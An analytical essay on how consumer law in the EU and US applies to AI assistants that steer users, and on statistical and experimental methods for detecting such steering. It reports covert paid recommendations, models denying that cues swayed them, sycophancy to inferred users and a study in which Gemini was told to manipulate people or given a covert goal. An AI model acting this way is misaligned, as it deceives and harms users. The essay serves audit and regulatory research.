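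On 2 December, Article 5 gained two more bans, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a developer can breach these bans without intending such images, if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the design and the safeguards are inadequate. A similar legal test for steering would suit the evidence testers can collect, because they can repeat a question and measure the result.

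### Consumer law in the EU

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) has been the main EU law on how businesses treat consumers since 2005. Its general clause bans a practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. More specific rules cover misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling. The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that they affected anyone.

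Accurate information can break these rules. The European Commission cites a Court of Justice ruling that true statements may mislead if their presentation distorts the consumer's decision. It also cites *Compass Banca* (2024), in which the court accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. Both rulings help a regulator who wants to challenge slanted wording in an AI answer.

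The directive can also apply to honest mistakes. In a 2015 case about UPC, a Hungarian cable company, the Court of Justice held that giving a single customer wrong information could be a misleading practice, whether or not the company meant to mislead. A shop could therefore be liable if its AI assistant invents a returns policy, even once, although the same error would probably fall outside Article 5 of the AI Act.

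On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. It isn't law, as the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. The Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that the regulation would keep the directive's core rules and lengthen its blacklist.

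The most relevant addition is a ban on online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares this ban with a similar one in the Digital Services Act, which covers only online platforms and exempts practices that fall under the existing directive. The new ban would cover any business with an online interface. In widespread cross-border cases, the Commission could itself impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

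It is less clear what this would mean for AI assistants. The proposal would give consumers rights when they use an AI agent to shop, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). But *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether it would protect people well enough when AI agents and personalised prices are involved.

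### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, treats deception and unfairness as separate grounds for a violation.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent or show that anyone lost money.

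Under a definition that Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The penalties are weaker than in Europe because the FTC generally can't obtain civil penalties for a first breach of section 5 itself. It usually seeks an order, and a company that breaks the order can then face penalties.

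| Law | Intent | Concealment | Effect on decisions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not required | Not always required | A substantially impaired decision, or the likelihood of one | Significant, or reasonably likely to be |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Not required | Not required | Behaviour distorted by exploiting a listed vulnerability | Significant, or reasonably likely to be |
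| UCPD | Not required | Only under some rules, such as hidden advertising | A likely change in the average consumer's decision, with no proof needed for blacklisted practices | No threshold |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Not required | Not required for the interface ban | As in the UCPD, or an interface likely to deceive or manipulate | No general threshold |
| FTC Act, deception | Not required | A misleading statement or omission | Likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice | No separate proof |
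| FTC Act, unfairness | Not required | Not required, but consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm | No separate test | Substantial, and not outweighed by benefits |

### A dearer washing machine

Suppose a shopping assistant keeps recommending a €420 washing machine because the manufacturer pays for the recommendation. A €380 machine would suit the same users equally well. The assistant never mentions the payment, and 500,000 people buy the more expensive machine as a result. Each of them loses €40, for a total of €20 million.

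Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator could make a good case on everything except harm. Users mistake a paid placement for the assistant's own judgement, which looks like deception, and the contract and system prompt would show the objective. To prove the effect, the regulator could have the company label the recommendation as sponsored for half its users and compare what the two halves buy. But €40 is unlikely to be a significant loss for most people who can afford a new washing machine, so the case would probably fail. If the assistant targeted people in heavy debt, Article 5(1)(b) might apply and €40 would matter more, though perhaps still not enough to count as significant harm.

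The UCPD fits much better. Its blacklist includes showing search results without disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. If a chatbot's recommendation counts as a search result, the authority has to prove only that someone paid, that the payment influenced the ranking and that the company didn't disclose it. If it doesn't count, the authority can argue that the company misleadingly hid its commercial intent, but would also have to show that this was likely to affect the average consumer's purchase. The price difference helps with that argument but isn't essential, since hiding the payment could be unlawful even if the sponsored machine were cheaper.

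The Digital Fairness Act would probably lead to the same result, with a larger possible fine. Its ban on manipulative interfaces might also apply if the content of a generated answer counts as part of an interface. The proposal's labelling rules for influencers look less useful. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, they cover businesses that promote products through "their popularity among their audience", which doesn't describe a chatbot well.

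In the United States, the FTC would most naturally allege deception. In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC allegations that it sold places in rankings it presented as objective. The assistant's recommendation is very similar. An unfairness case is also possible, because the FTC could count users' combined loss. The company behind the assistant would reply that users could have compared prices themselves and that sponsorship pays for a free service. The second argument is weak because the company could keep the sponsorship and disclose it.

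### Whether the threshold for harm is too high

The washing machine case supports the common objection that an assistant can cost its users €20 million and escape Article 5's ban because each user lost only a little. AI makes this easy because one system prompt can slant millions of conversations. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports a Commission estimate that manipulative online tactics of all kinds cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year, or about €23 for each of roughly 450 million people. The Commission uses the estimate to support its own proposal, and the figure isn't specific to AI, but it shows how a large total can consist of losses that few individuals would bother to report.

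Defenders of the threshold reply that a lower one would cover ordinary advertising. Advertisers routinely use emotion, repetition and flattering comparisons, and some customers later regret spending a few euros. If every such loss could lead to a fine of 7% of worldwide turnover, companies would have good reason to avoid all personalised recommendations, including helpful ones.

This reply is only partly convincing. Besides meeting the harm threshold, a regulator must prove a prohibited technique and a substantially impaired decision, and these requirements also protect advertisers. The UCPD has no harm threshold at all, and advertising has continued under it for two decades. But the UCPD also weakens the original objection, because the hidden payment for the washing machine is probably already illegal.

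The more serious gap is steering that nobody pays for. If the assistant favours the more expensive machine only because its training text contained more praise for that brand, there is no payment to disclose, and each loss is still too small for Article 5. A consumer authority could act if the assistant made a false claim about the machine, but its case would be harder if every sentence were accurate and only the selection were slanted. It would be better to let regulators add up small losses, as the FTC can, and weigh the total against the benefits of the practice than to lower the threshold for each person, which would be a crude solution. Most ordinary advertising should pass the weighing test, but a company that knew about a costly slant and could cheaply remove it would struggle to justify leaving it in place.

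## Testing whether the mistakes favour one side

Somebody has to show that a slant exists before a regulator can weigh its harm. The basic test is to ask the system about many decisions, find out which answers were wrong, and count how many of the mistakes favour each option. Most of the work goes into making the count fair.

1. Choose decisions with two or more clear options, and write down beforehand which option the system might favour.
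2. Get a reference answer for each case from people who don't know which system they are helping to test or who sponsors it.
3. Balance the cases so that each option is right equally often.
4. Put each case to the system several times, under the conditions that real users would meet.
5. Count the errors towards the suspected option separately from the errors away from it.

The test set should have equal numbers of cases where each option is right, because a system can only err towards an option when a different one is right. Suppose an assistant compares a bank's savings account with a rival's, and the rival's is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. If the assistant gets 10% of each kind of case wrong, it makes 90 errors towards the bank and 10 towards the rival. It then appears to favour the bank strongly, although it treats the two accounts identically. The two halves of the test set should also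 be about equally difficult, and each account should come first in half of the prompts in case the model favours whichever it reads first.

With three or more options, the tester can ignore errors that don't involve the option the AI is suspected of favouring. If each option is right equally often and careless mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, the AI should still wrongly choose that option about as often as it wrongly rejects it.

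Repeating each query shows how much the answers vary on their own. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) evaluated 1,536 answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews gave to product queries, and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. They also compared the consumer chatbots with the programming interfaces that testers often use for convenience. The web domains in the two sets of answers overlapped by only 12.0% on average for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. A test of the programming interface may therefore miss a bias in the answers that users see.

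An assistant can recommend different products and still favour the same few brands. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) put 207 questions to GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. In at least half of the topics, each assistant's favourite appeared among its top five recommendations more than 80% of the time. That is a consistent preference, but without reference answers nobody can tell whether it is an error, because the favourite may have been the best choice.

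### Choosing the reference answers

Reference answers can come from a panel of experts, from what later happened, or from published guidelines. A panel suits decisions that depend on the details of a case. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three physicians judge each medical case independently and took the majority view. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so none could match an answer to an earlier one.

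Experts often disagree, and the tester needs to know how much. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked 50 clinicians how soon the patients in 112 invented psychiatric cases needed care. Between five and eight clinicians rated each case on four levels of urgency. Their agreement was only 0.50, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. At least three-quarters of the raters chose the same level in 62 cases. In another 48, nearly all the raters were split between two neighbouring levels, so a system that picks either level hasn't clearly made a mistake.

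Judging advice by known outcomes avoids relying on anyone's opinion, but good advice can turn out badly through bad luck. A doctor who sends home a patient with a tiny risk of a heart attack may be right even if the patient then has one. The outcome may also be unknown. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, describes a tool that rated some patients as emergencies, 53% of whom did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Emergency department records wouldn't show whether those patients had needed to go.

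Guidelines exist before the test and anyone can check them, though they cover typical cases best and the people who write them may have commercial ties. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, combined guidelines with a panel to test OpenAI's consumer health tool. Three physicians rated 60 cases with the help of 85 guideline citations, with agreement of 0.90. All three were also authors of the study, so they were unlikely to be the uninformed judges that step 2 asks for. This may not have biased them, but an outside panel would have removed the doubt.

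A sensible rule is to score the answers against outcomes when they arrive soon and don't depend on the advice, against guidelines when they clearly settle the case, and against a blinded panel's judgement otherwise. Using two references is better still, because it shows whether the mistakes favour the same side under both.

Testers should count ties, where more than one answer is acceptable, separately from errors. In half of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases, two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent level in 60.8% of its responses to these cases, and in 72.7% when the choice was between going to an emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. None of these responses counts as an error. An assistant could likewise favour its sponsor in every tie and still get a perfect score, so the tester should also report how often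 ties go to the sponsor.

### A biased system and an inaccurate one

Suppose a tester gives two AI systems 1,000 cases each. Every case has two options, one of which earns money for the system's provider, and that option is the right choice in 500 of the cases.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 80 | 160 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 84% |
| Errors towards the option that pays | 58 | 83 |
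| Errors away from it | 22 | 77 |
| McNemar's statistic | 16.2 | 0.23 |

McNemar's test checks whether errors are equally likely to fall on either side. *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) gives its statistic as the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum. For System A that is (58 − 22)² / 80 = 16.2. If a system favoured neither side, its statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 16.2 about 6 times in 100,000. For System B the statistic is (83 − 77)² / 160 = 0.23, which chance alone would easily produce.

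The formula doesn't use the 920 cases that System A got right, but they matter for judging the size of the lean. System A recommends the paying option 536 times when it should do so 500 times, an excess of 36 per 1,000 users. Allowing for chance, the true excess is probably between 19 and 53.

System B's excess is 6, with a range from −19 to 31, so it shows no lean, though 1,000 cases can't rule out a modest one. System B is still the worse adviser for most purposes. It wrongly sends 83 people to the paying option, compared with System A's 58, and it wrongly sends more people the other way too. The test detects a push in one direction, which helps find a cause such as sponsorship, but it doesn't measure total harm.

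Real chatbots can lean much further to one side. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots the 112 psychiatric cases, with 28 at each level of urgency. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 (97.1%) recommended more urgent care than the case called for. Across all answers, the average recommendation was 0.47 levels too urgent. Every chatbot leaned towards more urgent care, and the pattern held when the researchers used the clinicians' ratings as the reference instead of their own labels.

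### When a lean is proper

A lopsided count of mistakes can have a good explanation. The cautious triage tool, which sends many patients to hospital needlessly to avoid missing an emergency, would fail McNemar's test badly even if patients wanted that caution.

The reasoning that gave a 1% threshold when a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm works for any pair of costs. If p is the chance of an emergency, sending the patient to hospital is the better choice whenever

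p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which is a 10% threshold. A patient might reasonably want a lower threshold if they have young children, or a higher one if they dread invasive procedures.

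The right threshold also depends on where people use the system. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, scores the same answers under three sets of penalties. One set gives a missed emergency a penalty of 50 and an unnecessary referral a small one. Another raises the penalty for an unnecessary referral to 8 because the hospitals are nearly full. The same lean towards referral could be sensible under the first set and wasteful under the second.

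So the tester should compare the system with the threshold instead of expecting equal numbers of errors on each side. Suppose 200 patients each have a 20% chance of an emergency, and a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 10%. A tool that sends them all to hospital causes about 160 false alarms and no misses. It looks biased when scored against what later happened, but every recommendation was correct. If it also sends in 100 patients who each have a 3% chance, the tester should count those 100 recommendations as errors. A panel can estimate the chance in each case, and the tester can convert each estimate into a recommendation using a threshold based on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm for the users. McNemar's test can then compare how often the system departs from these recommendations in each direction.

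Clinicians who say how soon a psychiatric patient needs care have already weighed, at least roughly, the harm of missing an emergency against that of a false alarm. The chatbots recommended more urgent care than the clinicians did, so the greater harm of a missed emergency doesn't by itself justify the extra urgency. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency fairly similarly and differed mostly in where they set the cutoffs between levels. Relabelling each chatbot's answers to correct its cutoffs raised accuracy without making it miss more emergencies.

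In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe a way to distinguish a misplaced threshold from poor judgement of the facts. They ask a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care, and separately ask what it recommends. The probability threshold that best fits its recommendations implies how many false alarms the model treats as equal to one miss. Their models were good at telling the cases apart, and gave an emergency a higher probability than a non-emergency in 95% to 99% of possible pairs. But the recommendations differed greatly. ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of emergencies, with false alarms in about 10% of non-emergencies. By default, the other models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false alarms in 12% to 28% of non-emergencies.

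A misplaced threshold probably explains much but not all of that gap. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, gave probability estimates that should have allowed it to catch more emergencies with the same number of false alarms. Yamin and colleagues couldn't reproduce ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its system prompt or exact configuration.

When there is no agreement on how harmful each kind of mistake is, a system can be roughly compared with human advisers. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* found that an older generation of symptom checkers recommended too much care 3.5 times as often as too little, while laypeople did so 1.5 times as often. Gourabathina and colleagues likewise found that most of their five models, which included GPT-4o, recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did.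 People's level of caution isn't necessarily right, but if a system is far more cautious than the experts it imitates, the difference needs to be justified.

### Pushing the system both ways

All these tests ask the system a plain question, whereas real users also mention what they want and what they have heard. A system may look neutral on plain questions but be swayed more easily towards one side when users add such cues. A direction-flipped audit checks for this by asking the same question with no cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with a matching cue favouring option B.

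Suppose a savings assistant recommends a bank's account and a rival's equally often when customers state no preference. It recommends the rival's account 60% of the time when customers say they prefer it, and the bank's 80% of the time when they say they prefer that one. Stating a preference therefore moves the odds of recommending the preferred account from 1:1 to 3:2 for the rival's and to 4:1 for the bank's. Testing the assistant only without a stated preference would show no bias toward either account.

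*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) reports such an audit of DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In the "triage" task, which is closer to the trolley problem than to hospital triage, a model chose which of two groups of people to save. The groups had between one and ten members and differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. The researchers used seven kinds of cue, such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group, a claimed survey result or a few examples of earlier choices. They ran each comparison eight times and listed each group first in four of those runs.

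The cues changed the models' choices by 15.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 points when the researchers repeated the plain question. Some combinations of model, group difference and cue had looked neutral at baseline, meaning only that the test couldn't distinguish the baseline from an even split. Of these, 44.4% responded unequally to the opposite cues. The figure was 39.3% on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and 8.8% on DailyDilemmas, which covers everyday moral problems. "Neutral" is harder to define on DailyDilemmas, where the two options rest on different values. Stricter definitions gave similar results for triage and BBQ.

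Of the statistically significant effects on the triage task, 17.7% were the opposite of what the cue was meant to produce. GPT-5.2 without reasoning moved away from the cue in 75% of its significant effects. In 78% of the sampled trials where a cue had backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. A tester should therefore trust the pattern of choices over the system's explanation.

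An unequal response isn't always a fault. On BBQ, the models tended to link bad traits with low-income people, and cues against the stereotype moved them much more than cues for it. Most users would want that asymmetry. The audit shows that a model can favour one side even when its baseline looks neutral. Because it used forced choices and very simple cues, it doesn't measure how often this happens in real advice about medicines or pensions.

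A similar experiment on politics shows why the baseline needs care. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models to American political surveys. With no cue about the user's politics, the answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the most partisan questions. That share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose by only 10 to 17 points when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

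Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a model that starts at 75% has little room to go up. That is a good reason to examine the neutral cases separately, as Blandfort and colleagues did. But the plain question may not have been neutral. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models what answer the unidentified user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. A tester can't fully remove such assumptions about the user, but can vary who seems to be asking and report the whole range of results.

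### How the test can mislead

Biased reference answers can completely hide a system's lean. Suppose the experts who judge System A's answers also favour the paying option, and share 36 of its 58 errors in that direction. Those 36 answers count as correct, which leaves 22 errors on each side and a McNemar statistic of zero. A biased panel can also make a fair system look slanted. Hiding the sponsor's name helps only if the experts can't guess it, and it doesn't remove a preference that the whole profession shares.

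The way a tester records answers can also change the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six models the four emergency cases from the ChatGPT Health study. The models recommended too little care in 17% of responses when they had to choose one of the lettered options in the original prompt. They did so in 50% of responses when they answered a rewritten message from the patient in prose, and in 21% when they answered the same message with a letter. Many of the prose answers told the patient to get care that day and go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared, and the judges scored that as a less urgent recommendation. The experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring, so a tester should try more than one format.

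Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had a clinician re-examine 15 disputed answers. The clinician's choice fell within the reference range in only 6, so some apparent errors may be disagreements between doctors. Measured error rates can also depend on how errors are defined. The systematic review of triage tools reports rates of insufficient care from 2% to 17.2%, and suggests that the lowest may reflect a narrower definition that counted only harmful cases.

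Unbalanced cases distort real studies as well as invented ones. ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases (65%) and too little in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). The error rates are much closer than the raw counts because there were twice as many non-urgent responses. When a tester can't balance the cases, comparing rates is safer than comparing counts.

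Small samples are a particular problem with accurate systems, because they make few errors and only errors can show whether a system favours one side. If eight of a system's ten errors favour its sponsor, the imbalance could still be chance, since ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* recommends using the usual formula only with at least 25 errors, and an exact calculation with fewer. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) uses a less conservative version for small samples, which would lower the 11% to about 7%, still above the usual 5% threshold.

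*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) illustrates how many cases a test needs. It describes a comparison of two models in which 6% of cases favour one and 4% favour the other. McNemar's test would detect this difference only about a quarter of the time with 500 cases, but nearly 80% of the time with 2,000. The same arithmetic applies when 6% of cases contain errors favouring one side and 4% contain errors favouring the other.

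Repeated queries can make a small sample look large. The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies rests on 64 responses to only four cases, which described two conditions. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for this clustering in their statistical tests, but no correction can show how the tool would handle emergencies they didn't test.

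Testing many products, user groups and cues will also produce some apparent leans by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% standard, a fair system has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The tester should name the main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple testing. Ramaswamy and colleagues planned eight tests and corrected for all of them. Only one effect remained significant, that of patients reporting that friends or family had played down or exaggerated their symptoms. In Blandfort and colleagues' audit, correction lowered the triage figure only from 44.4% to 43.0%, but lowered the BBQ figure from 39.3% to 28.6%.

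Even a large, well-balanced test can't detect steering that works only through true but slanted wording, because there are no errors to count. The tester has to measure the choices people make after reading the answer instead.

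## Testing whether the wording changes what people choose

In the lung cancer experiment, researchers gave two groups the same statistics in different words and compared how many people in each chose radiation. A tester can do the same with an AI answer by keeping the facts fixed, varying the presentation, and comparing the choices of people who read each version. The tester should assign the versions at random, so that the two groups are similar on average in age, health, wealth and attitude to risk. A difference in choices too large to be luck must then come from the presentation.

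### Holding the facts fixed

Writing two versions that differ only in presentation is hard. A reader should be able to work out either version from the other, as with survival and death rates. "The fund charges 1.5% a year" and "the fund is fairly expensive" fail this test, because only the first lets a saver calculate the cost. The tester can check the versions beforehand by showing them to separate groups and asking factual questions, such as how many patients die or what the fund costs. If one group knows less than the other, the versions differ in information and the tester needs to rewrite them.

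With that check in place, a trial of a real system could run as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of the system's answers, so that the trial covers what users normally see and not only the worst cases.
2. Write a neutral version of each answer with the same facts, for example by giving the survival rate and the death rate together.
3. Randomly give each reader either the original or the neutral version, without saying which it is.
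4. Ask for a choice, preferably one with a small real consequence. Write down beforehand which choice the original is suspected of favouring.
5. Compare how many people in each group make that choice.

The test includes a neutral version because a difference between two slanted answers shows only that wording matters, not which answer is influencing people's choices. No wording is perfectly neutral, so it helps to write two neutral versions. If readers of those two also choose differently, the baseline is uncertain and the tester should report that.

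Testing the effect of omitted facts requires a separate trial that compares the system's answer with a version that includes them. If people choose differently only when they see the missing facts, rewording the answer won't help.

An average can also hide steering. A sycophantic assistant might push bold savers towards more risk and cautious savers towards less, leaving the share who choose the risky fund unchanged. To detect this, the tester has to record which option each person favours before they read the answer, then count shifts towards that option separately from shifts away from it.

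### Putting a cost on the wording

A shift in choices shows that the wording has an influence, but it may not leave anybody worse off. Cheng and colleagues define a harmful case, which they call rhetorical misalignment, by comparing two readers of the same message. One is rational, and updates beliefs by the rules of probability before picking the option with the best expected payoff. The other is an actual person, whom the wording may sway. Rhetorical misalignment occurs when the actual reader can expect a lower payoff than the rational one, and its size is

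loss = rational reader's expected payoff − actual reader's expected payoff

Suppose a treatment works for 60 of 100 patients. Success is worth 10 points to a patient, failure is worth −5, and refusing the treatment is worth 0. A rational reader accepts it, because the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points. Now suppose the assistant writes only that the treatment fails in 40 of 100 patients, and 30% of readers refuse it. The average result falls to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points, so the loss from the wording is 1.2 points.

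Cheng and colleagues also compare both readers with someone who never gets the message. If everyone would have refused the treatment without it, the information could have been worth 4 points to them but was worth 2.8. A badly worded answer can therefore still be much better than no answer.

The definition usefully separates bad presentation from bad information, since a false statement that would mislead even a rational reader doesn't add to the gap. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what each outcome is worth. The calculation would record a loss when a patient refuses because she dreads side effects more than the scoring allows for, even though she hasn't made a mistake.

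### Medical questions with an AI analysis

Exam questions avoid that problem because each has one correct answer. In their human study, Cheng and colleagues used a pool of 363 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise. The 162 participants gave 939 responses. For each question, they chose an answer, rated their confidence, and read an analysis that one of eight models had written in advance. They could then change their answer, and did so in 27.58% of cases on average across the models.

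Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% because most of the changes that affected it were improvements. GPT-5.1 moved people from a wrong answer to the right one in 25.6% of responses and from the right answer to a wrong one in 2.4%. The rate of these harmful flips ranged from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a small open model, with an average of 2.81% when each model is weighted equally.

Some of the flips counted in that 2.81% followed analyses that were wrong, so the figure can't be read as the share of decisions that wording spoiled. Somebody who believes a false analysis has received bad information, however it is phrased. Among participants who started with the right answer, 10.3% abandoned it when the model's own answer was wrong, compared with 5.6% when the model was right.

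The 19 cases in which participants changed to a wrong answer even though the model had given the right one are better candidates for an effect of wording. One person who had correctly answered a question on cervical cancer switched because a phrase in the analysis about "disruption of normal cell cycle regulation" seemed to point to a different option. Cheng and colleagues class this as anchoring, but it could equally be an ordinary misunderstanding of a technical sentence.

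The study can't settle which it was, because nobody read the same analysis in neutral wording. It also had no group that reconsidered the question without help. That comparison matters because people often correct themselves on reflection. In 32 cases, a participant changed to the right answer after reading an analysis that gave a wrong one. Some harmful flips could likewise be second thoughts that went from right to wrong.

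Participants' explanations don't fill the gap. Participants wrote them after seeing the correct answers, so those who had made a mistake explained it with hindsight. Cheng and colleagues then decided which bias each explanation suggested, using written criteria and resolving disagreements by discussion. But the most common explanation, deference to the AI, doesn't by itself indicate a bias.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to doctors. Cheng and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and relied on their own reports of medical experience. An initial score below half suggests that many of them were less expert than the doctors for whom the exam is meant. Real experts might resist a misleading phrase more easily, or might trust a confident analysis less. (They might also be too sure of themselves to accept a correction, which would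 reduce the helpful flips.)

### Simulated readers with the same facts

In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues held the facts fixed but used simulated readers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a thorough analysis of each question, and models broke it into single claims and rewrote them in plainer language. For example, they changed "Adenovirus is notorious for causing outbreaks in settings like summer camps" to say that the virus is known to cause outbreaks where people gather. The eight models then had the same pool of claims to present in their own words.

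Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played both the rational reader and the biased one. If the two readers often picked different answers after reading the same text, Cheng and colleagues took this as a sign that the text could mislead a biased person. They repeated the test with the models choosing the facts as well as the wording.

| Model | Helpful flips (people) | Harmful flips (people) | Simulated readers disagree, shared facts | Simulated readers disagree, model's own facts |
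|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 25.6% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.2% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 2.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 2.7% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B, trained on example answers | 15.1% | 6.6% | 16.0% | 14.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B, also trained on preferred answers | 10.1% | 3.2% | 8.6% | 16.6% |

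With the facts fixed, the rational and biased readers were almost equally accurate for the strongest models. For GPT-5.1, the two readers disagreed on about four of 363 questions, and the rational reader was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the biased one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the biased reader did slightly better. There was a real gap for the small models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rational reader was right 80.1% of the time and the biased reader 74.0%.

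When the models chose their own facts, disagreement over GPT-5.1's answers rose to 9.9%. This suggests that for strong models, the selection of facts matters more than the wording. But their wording could still do harm when the answer is less clear than on exam questions, where a good analysis leaves little room for doubt. Framing had a large effect in the lung cancer experiment partly because both treatments were reasonable.

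The facts may also have changed along with the wording. Some of the neutral rewrites changed the meaning. One replaced "pathognomonic", which describes a sign that is enough by itself to establish a disease, with the weaker "characteristic". The rational reader's accuracy also ranged from 74.9% to 93.6% depending on which model wrote the message. If every message had conveyed the same facts, its accuracy should have been about the same for all of them. The weaker models probably lost or garbled some facts when they wrote up the claims.

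The simulated readers are an even bigger problem. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 60 simplified decisions, each with one neutral framing and six framings designed to trigger a bias. A model labelled the reader prompted to be biased as showing the relevant bias in 91% of cases with neutral wording and 92% to 94% with slanted wording. The wording made little difference, so this reader seemed biased mainly because of its prompt. The model also labelled the supposedly rational reader as biased in 69% to 87% of cases. Such simulations can cheaply identify answers worth testing with people, but their percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates of how many people an answer would mislead.

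### Conversations that argue for one side

The Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro, by Akbulut and colleagues, tested many more people's decisions. Of its 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Everyone first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read the one-sided cards. The rest talked to the model for at least five exchanges, half of them with the version told to use manipulative techniques and half with the version given only a covert goal.

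In the policy studies, people gave their view on a national issue and could then sign a petition or donate part of their payment. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a stable fund and a risky one, and could stake a small bonus on their strategy. In health, they compared two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks, and could give up part of their payment for a trial supply.

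The table gives the share of people who changed sides, among those who initially opposed the position the cards or the model argued for. The percentages are calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Domain | Slanted cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

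The finance conversations had by far the largest effect, including on what people did with their own money. Of those who had read the cards, 52% staked some of their bonus, compared with 60% of those who talked to the model with a covert goal and 62% of those who talked to the one told to manipulate. In the policy studies, more people signed the petition after a conversation, but there was no clear difference in donations. The health conversations had no clear effect on what people did, and the model with a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already held.

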